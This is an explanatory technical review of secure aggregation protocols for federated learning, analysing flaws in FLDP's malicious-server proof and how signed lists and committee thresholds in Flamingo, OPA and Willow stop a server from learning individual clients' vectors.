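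The errors in the experiments were much too small to do this job alone. FLDP stores gradient entries to four decimal places, which amounts to multiplying them by 10,000 and rounding. Each LWE error has a standard deviation of about 1.3 on that scale, or 0.00013 in the gradient's units. For 128 clients, Stevens and colleagues give the standard deviation of the summed errors as 0.0409, which is 128 × 3.2/10,000, where 3.2 is the width parameter of the error distribution. The correct figure is about 0.0014, because the standard deviation of a sum of independent errors grows only with the square root of their number.

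On either figure, the LWE errors are tiny beside the Gaussian noise that clients added before masking, whose total standard deviation was at least 1. To replace that noise, the LWE errors would have to be about 700 times as wide. Nothing in the paper suggests that this would slow the protocol, since the width had no effect on running time. A survey, *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024), describes the scheme as one in which the summed LWE errors satisfy differential privacy. This fairly describes the design, but in the configuration that Stevens and colleagues tested, almost all the protection came from the separate Gaussian noise.

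### The claim and the ideal oracle

Stevens and colleagues claim privacy against both semi-honest and malicious adversaries who control the server and a minority of the clients. They assume that n/2 + 1 of the n clients are honest, and they promise differential privacy "even in the presence of malicious clients and a malicious server". When they published the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2022, they still called the aggregation protocol "malicious secure" in the abstract.

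Theorem 1 is the formal basis for the claim. Let U be the set of clients and C the set of corrupt parties, which may include the server. The simulator can consult an ideal oracle that returns

Σ vᵤ over all u in U∖C, if U∖C has more than t members, and nothing otherwise.

Here U∖C is the set of honest clients, and t is a threshold. The theorem states that for every choice of t, U and C, an efficient simulator with access to this oracle can reproduce what the corrupt parties see in the real protocol, together with the protocol's output. If the theorem is right, a malicious server learns only a single sum over all the honest clients.

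This guarantee is stronger than most because FLDP's oracle does not let a malicious server leave out honest clients, unlike the ideal functionality that Bell-Clark and colleagues define for Willow. If three honest clients hold 4, 7 and 2, FLDP's oracle returns 13, while Willow's functionality would also let the server drop the last client and learn 11. Theorem 1 therefore rules out an FLDP server that can obtain 11.

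### How the proof treats dropouts and the server's set

Phones sometimes drop out, and the oracle has to account for this. Stevens and colleagues treat dropping out as adversarial behaviour, so a phone that loses its connection belongs to C. The honest clients are then exactly those that stay to the end, so the oracle needs to return only one sum.

Under this convention, dropouts count toward the limit on malicious clients. With 1,000 clients, the honest majority must number 501, so if 290 drop out, at most 209 others may be malicious. The theorem also gives no privacy guarantee to any client in C, including an honest phone that sent its masked vector and then lost its signal.

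The convention works when a client has really stopped responding, but it does not settle what happens when the server falsely declares that an honest, online client has stopped. The oracle's sum then includes that client's vector, but the sum the protocol computes from the server's list omits it.

The proof, in the paper's Appendix A, is a hybrid argument. It changes the real protocol one detail at a time, arguing at each step that the adversary cannot detect the change, until the simulation no longer uses the honest clients' inputs. The server's set U₁ appears in only one of the eleven steps, where the simulator makes the corrupt parties receive an abort if U₁ has fewer than t members. A later step replaces the protocol's output with the ideal one. No step covers a set that is large enough but omits honest clients whose vectors arrived, or a server that sends different sets to different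 clients.

The proof also assumes that the protocol for adding keys is secure against malicious parties. Stevens and colleagues state that Secure Vector Addition, with the two-reconstruction check, meets this requirement, but they do not prove it separately. The check detects incorrect totals, but Theorem 1 also requires privacy, including when the server's messages influence which keys the clients add.

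Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *ACORN*. They disputed Stevens and colleagues' claim that adding the keys securely reveals nothing about any one key, arguing that the sum itself leaks information about the keys. FLDP is exposed to this leak because, like Willow, it draws its keys from a narrow bell curve.

The objection identifies a gap in the proof, not a way to recover anyone's vector. The Hint-LWE results of 2023 suggest that schemes of this kind can tolerate such a leak if they use wider distributions. However, Stevens and colleagues chose their parameters by estimating the difficulty of ordinary LWE, so their security estimate does not account for the leak.

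### The version labelled malicious-secure

The paper's final protocol is called "Malicious-Secure NoisyBatchGradient". Each client computes its gradient, clips it, adds Gaussian noise and converts the result to whole numbers modulo q. The clients then add these vectors with Secure Vector Addition, the protocol for adding keys. As written, this version does not use the masking protocol, so it uses no LWE. It also does not mention the two-reconstruction check, without which Stevens and colleagues consider Secure Vector Addition secure only against semi-honest parties.

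Taken literally, the protocol would also be much less efficient, because clients would have to secret-share whole gradients instead of short keys. With 478 clients, gradients of 100,000 entries and blocks of 100, each client would send about 477,000 numbers. With masking, each would send 100,000 numbers to the server and fewer than 4,000 to other clients.

The reference is probably a slip, since the rest of the paper presents LWE masking as its main contribution and measures its speed. But the difference affects what a reader can conclude about a malicious server. In the masking protocol, the server announces the participants, while Secure Vector Addition has no such step. Theorem 1 is about the masking protocol, not the protocol with "malicious-secure" in its name.

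### Parameters, speed and accuracy

The modulus q grows with the number of clients because the sum of their 16-bit entries must fit below it. For 478 clients, the largest possible sum is about 31.3 million, and q is 31,352,833. The key must also grow, from 710 numbers for 478 clients to 750 for 1,000, to keep security at 128 bits or more.

The error width stays at 3.2 throughout. Regev's proof that LWE is as hard as certain lattice problems requires a width above 2√d, where d is the key length, which is about 53 for a key of 710 numbers. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that no such proof covers their choice. They rely instead on the absence of known attacks that exploit narrow errors, and point out that the designers of FrodoKEM, an LWE encryption scheme then being considered for standardisation in the United States, made a similar choice.

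Stevens and colleagues timed the masking protocol with vectors of 100,000 entries, using single-threaded Python on a rented server. They compared these times with the published times for the 2017 protocol, which cover 500 and 1,000 clients with either none or 30% of them dropping out.

| Clients | Dropouts | FLDP, server | FLDP, client | 2017 protocol, server | 2017 protocol, client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
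| 478 | none | 0.31 s | 0.08 s | 2.0 s | 0.85 s |
| 478 | 29% | 0.50 s | 0.09 s | 143 s | 0.85 s |
| 1,000 | none | 0.67 s | 0.09 s | 4.9 s | 1.7 s |
| 1,000 | 29% | 21.9 s | 0.10 s | 414 s | 1.7 s |

The gain is largest when clients drop out, because FLDP has no pairwise masks to regenerate. The reduction in communication was smaller. For 500 vectors of length 20,000, FLDP clients sent 1.7 times as much data as the bare vectors contain, compared with 2 times for the 2017 protocol. All these measurements assume semi-honest parties, so they do not include the overhead that protection against a malicious server would add.

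Stevens and colleagues measured accuracy by training two image classifiers, one on MNIST's handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10's small colour pictures. They compared the results with those of Abadi and colleagues, who had trained with differential privacy on a trusted server. All privacy budgets use δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Data | Privacy budget ε | Trusted server | FLDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | at most 2 | 95% | 95% |
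| MNIST | at most 8 | 97% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | at most 4 | 70% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | at most 8 | 73% | 70% |

Without noise, the same two models reached 99.2% and 77.4% accuracy. Stevens and colleagues trained each model in a single process, wrote the noisy gradients to files, and later fed them to a simulation of the aggregation. The accuracy results therefore show the effect of clipping and Gaussian noise, but the errors from LWE masking did not affect training.

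### Does later work rely on FLDP?

Three of the paper's six authors, Stevens, Near and Skalka, soon presented SHARD in *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022). SHARD is a protocol for short vectors and up to 100 million clients, and it uses no LWE masks. Each client splits its vector into pieces, usually two, and contributes each piece to the sum of a different small group, so no group's total reveals anything about its members' vectors. SHARD keeps a reconstruction check like FLDP's, and its proof also counts dropouts as part of the adversary.

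However, its assumptions are more explicit than FLDP's. It assumes that the list of clients is public before the protocol starts, that the clients have secure channels to one another, and that the server does not create fake clients.

ACORN includes an aggregation protocol with Ring-LWE masks that Bell and colleagues describe as similar to FLDP. But they built it on the 2020 pairwise-masking protocol and wrote their own security proof, which accounts for the leak from the key sum.

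Distributed HDMM (Sedimo and colleagues, December 2025), which Near also co-authored, combines secure aggregation with differential privacy for census-style statistics. It has much the same aim as FLDP, including confidentiality against a malicious server when most clients are honest. However, it adds the clients' vectors using the 2020 protocol of Bell and colleagues, and it does not cite the FLDP paper. Its privacy claim against a malicious server therefore depends on that protocol, and a gap in FLDP's proof would not affect it.

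## What goes wrong when the server says who took part?

In FLDP, the server tells clients whose keys to add, and in many other schemes with LWE masks it tells the committees. Under this arrangement, server-declared participation, the other parties learn the participant list only from the server. A malicious server can leave an honest client off the list. It can also give different lists to different parties and, if it obtains a sum for each list, subtract one sum from the other.

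### Nobody else sees who dropped out

In *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) let the server decide which clients have dropped out. (This is not the group that designed SASH.) They assume that the network delivers messages within a known time, so a client counts as a dropout if its vector misses a deadline. The server keeps a list of the clients that met the deadline, and the clients fetch this list before they help unmask anything.

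The other clients cannot tell whether a missing client's message was lost or the server suppressed it. Even the missing client knows only that it sent its vector, not whether the vector arrived, and it could complain to the others only through the server.

Having an outside party pick the clients for each round does not solve this. In *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, a thesis on malicious servers, Gilbert (2022) points out that the server could still declare which of the chosen clients had disconnected. Gilbert says the server has this power in every secure aggregation method the thesis discusses, including FLDP.

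If the server gives every client the same false account of who took part, the damage is limited. In the earlier example with three LWE ciphertexts, a server that reports client 3 as a dropout gets the sum of the first two vectors, (1, 5), instead of the total, (3, 6). It could have got the same result by discarding client 3's message on arrival, so protocols usually permit such a sum.

### Two lists give two sums

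The more serious problem arises when the server gives different clients different lists of who took part. Liu and colleagues observe that a malicious server can send a full list to one client and a shorter list to another, which leaks information about the clients missing from the shorter one. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou similarly observe that an active server could send different client sets to different committee members and learn something about the honest clients.

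The leak comes from the additive property that makes these schemes efficient. Each committee member adds up its shares of the keys on its list, so members with the full list produce shares of a different key sum from members with the shorter list. In the three-client example, the keys are 12, 45 and 80. A server with both sums would hold the following values, all modulo 1000 except the decoded totals.

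| | All three clients | Clients 1 and 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key sum | 137 | 57 | 80 |
| Ciphertext sum | (261, 381) | (502, 240) | (759, 141) |
| Decoded total | (3, 6) | (1, 5) | (2, 1) |

The last column contains client 3's key, ciphertext and vector. With the key 80, the server can calculate 7 × 80 = 560 and 13 × 80 = 1040, which is 40 modulo 1000. Subtracting (560, 40) from client 3's ciphertext leaves (199, 101), which rounds to (200, 100) and decodes to (2, 1).

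The server can get client 3's vector without the key by subtracting one decoded total from the other. A protocol that kept the key sums secret but let the server decode both totals would leak just as much.

How much the subtraction reveals depends on how the lists overlap. If the longer list has five extra clients, the server learns only the sum of those five vectors. If the lists share no clients, subtracting the totals isolates nobody. This is why the 2020 protocol of Bell and colleagues can allow several sums and still protect individuals. According to Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's summary, it guarantees that each honest input enters at most one sum, along with at least a fixed fraction of the other honest inputs. The sums in the table break this rule because both include clients 1 and 2.

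Adding noise for differential privacy would not fix this in a scheme that divides the noise among the clients, as FLDP does. When the server subtracts one total from the other, the inputs and noise of every client on both lists cancel, leaving the singled-out client's input protected only by that client's share of the noise. With 128 clients, the standard deviation of that share is about an eleventh of that of the total noise, and the Rényi bound on what the server learns about the client is 128 times the bound for the total.

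### What the subtraction requires

The server can unmask a vector by subtracting one key sum from another only if both sums involve the same masked vectors. If clients draw new keys for every round, key sums from different rounds have no keys in common, so their difference unmasks nothing. The danger is that the server obtains a second key sum within one round. In OPA, each client encrypts its identity and the round number together with each key share, and an honest committee member responds only once per round, so the server cannot reuse the same shares later.

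Even an honest-but-curious server can obtain two key sums without breaking any rule if a committee answers twice. The committee might release one sum, then release another because the server reports that a late vector has arrived.

Totals from different rounds can also leak information, but for another reason. Gilbert cites So and colleagues, who found that private information can leak over many rounds of training, partly because different clients take part each time and partly because the model carries information from one round to the next. This can happen even when each round reveals exactly one permitted sum.

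The second requirement is that enough parties respond to each list. If the server needs t shares to reconstruct a key sum, it needs t responses for the full list and t for the shorter one. An honest party that responds once can help with only one of them, while a colluding party can help with both. Liu and colleagues give two examples:

- Four honest clients use a threshold of 2. Clients 1 and 2 receive a list of the first three clients, while clients 3 and 4 receive a list of all four. Each list gets two responses, so the server can isolate client 4's mask.
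- Six clients use a threshold of 4, and two of them are malicious. Two honest clients receive one list and the other two receive another. The malicious clients respond to both, so each list gets four responses.

The counting argument behind the 2017 protocol's threshold applies here too. If c of the n clients collude with the server, a threshold t with 2t > n + c prevents the server from obtaining a second sum. A threshold of 3 would have protected the four clients, and a threshold of 5 would have protected the six.

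### Why the proof fails

The simulator in a privacy proof works only from the ideal party's answer. Suppose again that three honest clients hold 4, 7 and 2, and that the ideal party gives out only the total, 13. If the real server can also learn that the first two inputs add up to 11, the simulator must include a second sum in its fake record. It has no information about that sum, so with arithmetic modulo 100, its best guess is right about once in 100 times. Anyone who knows the three inputs can therefore usually spot the fake by checking whether the second sum is 11.

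Such a proof fails for any choice of masks because the ideal party and the real protocol reveal different information. The designer must either show that the server cannot get a second sum or define an ideal party that also reveals it.

Liu and colleagues explain that their proof for semi-honest parties fails if a malicious server can declare honest clients to be dropouts at any stage. The proof's simulator has only the sum over one fixed set of honest clients, so it lacks the information to imitate the rest of the run.

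Their proof for a malicious server therefore uses a different ideal party, which lets the adversary choose a subset of the honest clients while the protocol is running. This party returns the sum for that subset only if the subset has at least t − c members. In one step of the proof, the simulator aborts if clients have signed two different lists. Liu and colleagues argue that this cannot happen when the threshold is high enough.

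Even a single list of participants is a problem if the server can choose it late. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou call the malicious case "tricky" because the server can drop clients after seeing their masked inputs. The simulator has to send fake masked vectors for all honest clients before the server chooses which of them to include. If it makes the three vectors consistent with a total of 13 and the server then drops the client with input 2, the remaining two must unmask to 11.

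OPA solves this with a second mask. Each client computes this mask by hashing a short random seed, which the server can recover only later, from the committee's responses. The proof models the hash function as a random oracle, an ideal random function whose output at a given point the simulator may choose if no one has queried that point yet. The simulator can therefore send vectors that contain no inputs, wait until the server has chosen a list of clients, ask the ideal party for the sum of those clients' inputs, and set one hash output so that the total equals that sum.

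### Matching shares, matching lists and true lists

Three properties are easy to confuse: whether the shares that parties report are consistent with each other, whether the parties hold the same list of participants, and whether that list is accurate. A protocol can check the first without checking the other two.

FLDP's two-reconstruction check concerns the shares. In the earlier Shamir example, parties 1, 2 and 3 added their shares of the secrets 5 and 9 and got 4, 11 and 1, which encode the sum 14. Suppose party 3's list of participants omits the owner of the first secret, so party 3 reports only its share of the second secret, which is 4. Parties 1 and 2 still reconstruct 14, but all three parties reconstruct 0 (modulo 17), so the check fails.

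A share check can therefore expose conflicting lists, but only to someone who sees totals computed from both. A client that sees totals from only one list will find them consistent, even if the list is false.

Clients can use signatures to check whether they hold the same list. Each client signs the list it received, the server forwards the signatures, and clients continue only if enough others have signed the same list. *Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) describes the guarantee as agreement among more than a threshold number of users about who has dropped out. It adds that the check protects privacy against active adversaries only with a suitable threshold. In the two examples from Liu and colleagues, the clients exchange signatures, but both lists pass because the threshold is too low.

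Clients can all agree on a list that is false. If the server tells them that client 3 has dropped out, the others can honestly sign that statement. A receipt would help client 3 prove that the server had received its vector, and *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes a protocol that adds signed inclusion messages and acknowledgments to constrain the server's later decisions. But if no receipt arrives, no one can tell whether the server withheld it or the network lost a message. Agreement on a sufficiently long list is more realistic than a guarantee that the list is true, and it prevents subtraction if each honest party responds only once.

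### Which checks does FLDP include?

Of these three properties, Stevens and colleagues check only the first, though their proof also considers the length of the list.

| Property | What it would establish | In the FLDP paper |
|---|---|---|
| The shares match | The totals a client sees fit one polynomial | Checked by reconstructing twice |
| The list is long enough | At least t clients are on it | Considered in the proof |
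| The lists match | Enough clients hold the same list | No check stated |
| The list is true | Missing clients really stopped responding | No check stated |

The size condition is weaker than it looks because it counts every client in the server's set, including corrupt ones, whereas the ideal oracle requires more than t honest clients.

The share check might still give some protection against conflicting lists. In the protocol for adding keys, each client broadcasts its totals to all the others, so if every broadcast reached everyone, clients with different lists would normally notice a mismatch. Stevens and colleagues do not make this argument or specify what carries the broadcasts. If phones can reach one another only through the server, the server controls which totals each client sees. In the speed tests, which assumed semi-honest parties, clients sent their totals to the server for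 reconstruction, so they could not run the check themselves.

The counting argument is hard to apply to FLDP because FLDP assumes only a bare honest majority. With 478 clients, of whom 238 collude, the threshold would have to be at least 359 to rule out two sums. Only 240 clients are honest, so no run could finish without the colluders' help. Security with abort allows this, but the colluders could then block every result. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou note that earlier protocols often required two thirds of the parties to be honest in the malicious setting. Stevens and colleagues state their theorem for every t and do not discuss this trade-off.

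Gilbert criticised FLDP on this point in two sentences of a July 2022 literature review. Gilbert noted that Stevens and colleagues claimed robustness to a malicious server but "did not investigate how the server might break protocol", and objected that the server declares which clients are participating and so controls how they interact.

The first objection is fair because the proof does not cover a server that sends conflicting or false sets. The second is too broad to count against FLDP in particular, because the 2017 protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues also relies on the server to report dropouts. However, the malicious-server version of that protocol makes clients sign the list, while FLDP gives no reason why the server's announcements cannot produce more than one sum.

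This gap in the argument does not demonstrate a break in FLDP. Gilbert does not work through an attack on it, and the thesis's general attacks on secure aggregation depend on fake or compromised clients. The gap may be repairable, because Stevens and colleagues allow any suitable aggregation protocol to add the keys, and one that already ensures that clients use a single list could supply the missing step. The proof would still need an ideal party that lets the server exclude honest clients.

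### LWE remains hard

In the example, the server subtracts 57 from 137, two numbers that the other parties helped it obtain. It never works out a key from a ciphertext, and LWE remains as hard to solve as before. Longer keys or wider errors would make the lattice problem harder but wouldn't affect the subtraction.

The Hint-LWE assumption does not cover this case either. It assumes that the attacker knows the sum of a secret s and a random value r, but not r itself. Here s is client 3's key, 80, and r is the sum of the other two keys, 57. The server learns s + r from the first answer, which the assumption allows, but it also learns r from the second.

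The same failure occurs in systems that don't use lattices. Liu and colleagues considered LWE for their masks but judged it too slow and its parameters too large, so they used a generator based on a Diffie–Hellman assumption. Their masks combine by multiplication, so a server with two combined masks would divide one by the other.

*DIST-FL* (2026) describes a related weakness in systems that combine updates inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. In its example, the protected program receives updates from 50 clients and applies Krum, a rule that selects one update as the result. If the server can run the program again without one client's update and the result changes, the first result was that client's update. The server doesn't have to break the processor's protection, because it needs only the program's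 ordinary output for two different sets of clients.

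## How can a committee be kept to a single list of participants?

The older remedy is for the parties to compare signed lists, as described above. OPA, by Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, drops this comparison and instead requires the server to get answers from so many committee members that it cannot collect enough for two lists.

### Signing the list

In the malicious-server version of the 2017 protocol, Bonawitz and colleagues add one round trip between masking and unmasking. The server lists the clients whose masked vectors arrived and sends the list to each of them. A client aborts if the list has fewer than t names. Otherwise it signs the list and returns the signature. Each client releases the shares that unmask the sum only after the server shows it at least t valid signatures on the same list it signed.

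An honest client signs only one list, but a colluding client can sign several. In the earlier configuration with 300 clients, 99 of them colluding, and t = 201, two lists would need 402 signatures. The 201 honest clients can supply one each and the 99 colluders two each, for a total of 399, which is too few for both lists. This check requires clients to stay online longer.

Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, reduced the overhead of pairwise masking by letting each client exchange masks and shares with only a small random set of neighbours. Ma and colleagues explain why the neighbours still have to compare what the server tells them about who has dropped out. Either client's key is enough to compute the mask a pair shares, so the server can rebuild all of client i's pairwise masks from the keys of i's neighbours. To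 get shares of those keys, it would tell other clients that the neighbours had dropped out. It would also tell the neighbours that i was online, so that they released their shares of i's private mask. This would expose i's vector even though no honest client had released both kinds of share for the same client.

In the 2020 protocol, the neighbours of each client therefore agree on who has dropped out. This local agreement does not put all clients on one list. That fits the weaker guarantee described earlier, which lets a malicious server learn several sums over separate groups. Ma and colleagues count six round trips for each sum in this protocol, three to set up the masks and three to compute the result.

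### Flamingo's cross-check

Flamingo moves the comparison from the clients to a committee, whose members Ma and colleagues call decryptors. An ordinary client sends one message containing its masked vector and the encrypted seeds of its masks, and can then leave. As in the 2017 protocol, each client has pairwise masks and one private mask, and the server may recover only one of the two kinds for any client.

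The server labels every client "online" or "offline". Each decryptor signs the labels it received, and the server forwards the signatures to the others. A decryptor continues only if at least two thirds of the committee have signed the same labels. Ma and colleagues used 60 decryptors in their experiments, so each would need 40 matching signatures. Two conflicting sets of labels would need 80 signatures in total, but if fewer than a third of the decryptors are corrupt, the server can get at most 60 + 19 = 79.

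The decryptors also check that enough clients are online and that these clients' pairwise masks still link them all. If some online clients formed a separate cluster, their pairwise masks would cancel within it and the server could read the cluster's sum.

Flamingo's setup requires at least the one-third limit on corrupt and dropout decryptors mentioned earlier. Over a whole training run, Ma and colleagues require that twice the dropout fraction plus the corrupt fraction stay below a third. Dropouts count twice because some decryptors may drop out during setup and never receive a share of the decryption key, and others may drop out in a later round. With 60 decryptors and a dropout rate of 10% at each stage, at most 7 may be corrupt.

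A decryptor needed only about 0.1 seconds of computation to compare labels for a sum over 1,000 clients. The extra round trip matters more, but it involves only the committee. In a simulated network, Flamingo trained a model on the Extended MNIST images of handwritten characters in about 40 minutes, compared with roughly 3.5 hours for the 2020 protocol.

### One message from each party

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou published One-shot Private Aggregation (OPA) at CRYPTO 2025. In OPA, each client and each committee member sends one message per round.

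1. The server opens the round and announces the committee, which a public source of randomness selects. Each client draws a fresh seed, expands it into an LWR or LWE mask and adds the mask to its vector.
2. The client splits the seed into Shamir shares and encrypts one for each committee member. It sends the masked vector and the encrypted shares to the server and can then leave.
3. The server works out which clients' messages arrived complete. It sends each member this list and the shares meant for that member. The member decrypts the shares, adds them up and returns the total.
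4. Once the server has totals from r members, it reconstructs the sum of the seeds, expands it into the summed mask and subtracts that from the sum of the masked vectors.

To protect against a malicious server, each client also adds the second mask described earlier, which it makes by hashing another seed. Committee members pass on their shares of this seed without adding them up.

Liu and colleagues had already combined additive masks with summed Shamir shares in 2022, but their protocol took three rounds and used all the clients as the committee. OPA needs no setup phase. Its seeds are new in every round, so committee members keep nothing between rounds and the committee can change each time, but in Flamingo and LERNA members have to keep key shares.

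Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou call a generator of such additive masks "seed-homomorphic". The LWE version of OPA needs the Hint-LWE assumption, but the LWR version doesn't, since its masks contain no separate error that a sum could reveal, and its seeds are uniformly random modulo q.

The LWR version still has rounding errors, which OPA removes with an encoding that gives the exact sum. With n clients, each multiplies its input by Δ = n · 2^κ, adds a random number from 0 to 2^κ − 1, and adds 1. Take three clients with inputs 4, 7 and 2, and let 2^κ = 8, so that Δ = 24. If the random numbers are 3, 6 and 5, the encoded inputs are 100, 175 and 54, which add up to 329. Rounding can lower this total by at most 2. The server divides the total by 24 to get a number between 13.6 and 13.8, rounds it up to 14, and subtracts 1 to get 13. This always works because the random numbers, the added ones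 and the rounding errors add up to at least 1 and at most Δ.

### Why the server cannot serve two lists

Suppose that the committee has m members, of whom t collude with the server, and that the server needs r answers to reconstruct a sum. The colluders can answer for any number of lists. For each list, the server still needs r − t honest answers. There are m − t honest members, each of whom answers once, so two lists are impossible if

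2(r − t) > m − t,

which simplifies to r > (m + t)/2.

With m = 100 and t = 30, r must be at least 66. Each list then needs 36 honest answers, so two lists need 72, and only 70 members are honest. With r = 65, each list would need 35 and the server could just manage both. (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou at one point give the number of honest members as r − t, but this is a misprint, since the inequality that follows uses m − t.)

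This is the condition that Bonawitz and colleagues used in 2017, 2t > n + c, with committee members in place of clients. OPA's new step is to rely on it without a signing round. Some honest members may still receive a different list and answer it without noticing. Their totals are shares of another sum, but there are too few to reconstruct it. The simulator in the proof relies on the same count. If 66 members are needed for the main list, at most 34 others can have answered a different one. Together with the 30 colluders' shares, their answers fix at most 64 points on a client's polynomial, too few to determine it.

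This argument requires two conditions. First, an honest member must never answer twice in a round, so it has to remember within the round that it has already replied, although it keeps nothing between rounds. Second, any number of shares below r must reveal nothing about the secret. Ordinary Shamir sharing meets this condition, and the proof is written for that case. The benchmarks use packed sharing, in which somewhat fewer than r shares can already reveal something about the packed secrets, so the rule would need a separate justification there.

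A high threshold also makes the protocol easier to stop. With r = 66, the round fails if 35 members stay silent, so if all 30 colluders refuse to answer, 5 honest dropouts are enough to stop it. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou require the corrupt and dropout fractions of the committee to add up to less than a third. This is consistent with setting r to about two thirds of m, which is also Flamingo's minimum. OPA therefore saves a round of communication but doesn't tolerate more corruption than Flamingo.

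### Tying shares to a round and a model

The counting argument applies to one round, so OPA also relies on the round number that clients encrypt with each share. A member aborts if that number is not the current one.

Committee members also need to know which round it is. Ma and colleagues noticed that a server could ask decryptors for a client's pairwise masks in one round, then ask for the client's private mask from that same round while claiming to be in a later one. Flamingo's decryptors therefore include the round number in the labels they sign. OPA's members exchange no messages, so each needs to get the current round number from a source other than the server.

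A server can also treat clients differently by sending them different models. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou cite an attack by Pasquini and colleagues in which the server chooses the models so that only one client's contribution remains in the sum. A single participant list does not prevent this attack, because every client did take part.

As a defence, OPA and TAPAS make the public matrix A depend on the current model, so clients with different models use different matrices. In the earlier LWE example, three clients used A = (7, 13), and their total decoded to (3, 6). If client 3 had received another model and so used (9, 4), its ciphertext would be (919, 421). The server would still learn the key sum, 137, but after subtracting 137 × (7, 13), it would decode (5, 9). With realistic dimensions, it would get noise. Flamingo achieves the same effect by adding a hash of the model to the seed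 of each pairwise mask, so the masks cancel only between clients that received the same model.

### Which signatures remain

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou present OPA as an alternative to the signatures that earlier protocols use against a malicious server, but it replaces only the signatures on the participant list. Clients still have to sign their own messages, according to a later remark in the paper.

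The basic protocol doesn't bind a client's identity to the message sent in its name. A malicious server could therefore forge messages with inputs of zero for every client except one. The committee would see a single list of the right length, and every member would answer once, but the sum would be the remaining client's vector. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou point out that the attack works even if all the clients are honest, and the threshold rule doesn't prevent it.

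They propose that each client sign its messages, which requires a PKI covering all the clients. Aggregate signatures, which compress many signatures into one, would reduce the communication. They concede that the requirement may be too burdensome for some applications, including the one Willow is designed for, but say that any system without signatures remains vulnerable to the attack. Differential privacy would limit what the server learns in that case, but would not prevent the attack.

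Clients attach the signatures to messages they already send, so the signatures add no round. In a deployment, though, OPA differs less from Flamingo than the phrase "alternative to signatures" suggests, because both need trusted public keys for the clients and a committee that the server cannot choose. OPA's committee members also do more work when the server may be malicious, because they forward a share of the second seed for every client they serve. The server then has to reconstruct all those seeds one by one.

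### Committee size and speed

The number of corrupt clients on a randomly drawn committee depends on chance. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou assume that 1% of all clients are corrupt and 1% of committee members drop out. For a committee of 50, they bound the probability of exceeding the one-third limit at about 5 in 100,000.

The assumption that only 1% of clients are corrupt matters a great deal. The benchmarks use m = 50 and r = 34, and the threshold rule then allows up to 17 corrupt members. If a fifth of all clients were corrupt, a random committee of 50 would include 18 or more of them about once in 160 draws. Training can take thousands of rounds, so if each round drew a new committee, at least one would almost certainly exceed that limit. With 200 members and r = 134, the chance falls to about 3 in a million per draw, but each client must encrypt four times as many shares.

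Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou tested the speed of the LWR version on a laptop processor with a simulated network. The total times below are for 1,000 clients, with no dropouts in the two older protocols.

| Protocol | Server | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues, 2017 | 71.3 s | over 5.7 s |
| Bell and colleagues, 2020, with 50 neighbours | 10.1 s | 0.146 s |
| OPA | 0.31 s | 0.039 s |

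These times are for vectors with a single entry, so they mainly reflect the overhead of masks, shares and messages. They include simulated network delays, which account for most of OPA's 0.31 seconds. Its server's computation took about 0.03 seconds. The simulated devices were close together, with base delays of at most 100 microseconds. Over longer distances, OPA's lead would probably grow, because each additional round trip would take longer.

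With 1,000 entries, OPA's server was still the fastest, but Flamingo's clients were faster when there were few of them. Model updates usually have far more than 1,000 entries. For 20,000 clients and vectors of 50,000 entries, Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou estimate that an OPA client sends 2.36 megabytes per round. A LERNA client would send 0.91 megabytes, but LERNA's setup is so large that it would use less data in total only after more than 1,300 rounds.

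OPA is no longer the fastest design of this kind. In *DisAgg*, clients split the update vectors themselves into shares, and a small committee adds these up without any masks. It processed vectors of 100,000 entries from 100,000 clients 4.6 times as fast as OPA. However, its privacy claim covers only an honest-but-curious server and a limited fraction of colluding clients, whereas OPA also protects against a malicious server.

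### A single list can still be too short

None of these mechanisms makes the server include everyone. It could send all committee members the same list with only one honest client on it. Every signature would match, and the threshold rule would be satisfied because the server requests only one sum, but that sum would reveal the client's vector. Some party other than the server therefore has to reject lists that are too short, and so does the ideal party in the proof.

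In the 2017 protocol, each client rejects a participant list with fewer than t names. If at most c clients collude, the sum therefore includes at least t − c honest inputs. Flamingo's decryptors require at least (1 − δ)n online clients, where n is the number selected and δ is the largest dropout fraction the protocol allows. If η is the corrupt fraction, the sum includes at least (1 − δ − η)n honest inputs, or 800 when n is 1,000 and both fractions are 10%.

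Flamingo's ideal party receives the set of clients that actually dropped out, then lets the adversary choose a different set of clients to be summed, as long as that set is large enough. In this example, the server can therefore exclude any clients it chooses, up to 10% of the total, even if every phone responds. A designer cannot set δ much lower, because an honest server would then often get no result at the dropout rates that Google observed.

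Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou state the same minimum for OPA, and their ideal party returns nothing if more than δn clients are missing. In the protocol as written, however, only the server checks the length of the list. The committee members check the clients' identities and the round number but do not count the clients. A malicious server can skip its check, so the proof holds only if the members also refuse short lists, as Flamingo's decryptors do.

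## Can other parties check what the server adds up?

In Flamingo and OPA, committee members receive separate key material for each client they help to unmask. Willow's committee receives one ciphertext, a sum that the server has already computed. This saves the committee a great deal of work, but the committee can't tell whether the encrypted sum covers one client or a million. To protect against a malicious server, Willow has other parties check the addition before the committee decrypts anything.

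### One message with two ciphertexts

Bell-Clark and colleagues at Google designed Willow for phones that check in one at a time. If ten suitable phones check in every second, the server needs over 15 minutes to gather 10,000, and the first may disconnect before the last check in. A protocol in which clients exchange keys with one another must keep them all waiting. A Willow client sends a single message when it is ready and needs no information about who else is taking part.

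Each client's message contains the client's vector, encrypted with a Ring-LWE mask under a fresh masking key, and the masking key, encrypted under the committee's public key. The server adds up the masked vectors and, separately, the encrypted keys. The committee decrypts only the sum of the keys, which the server uses to unmask the sum of the vectors.

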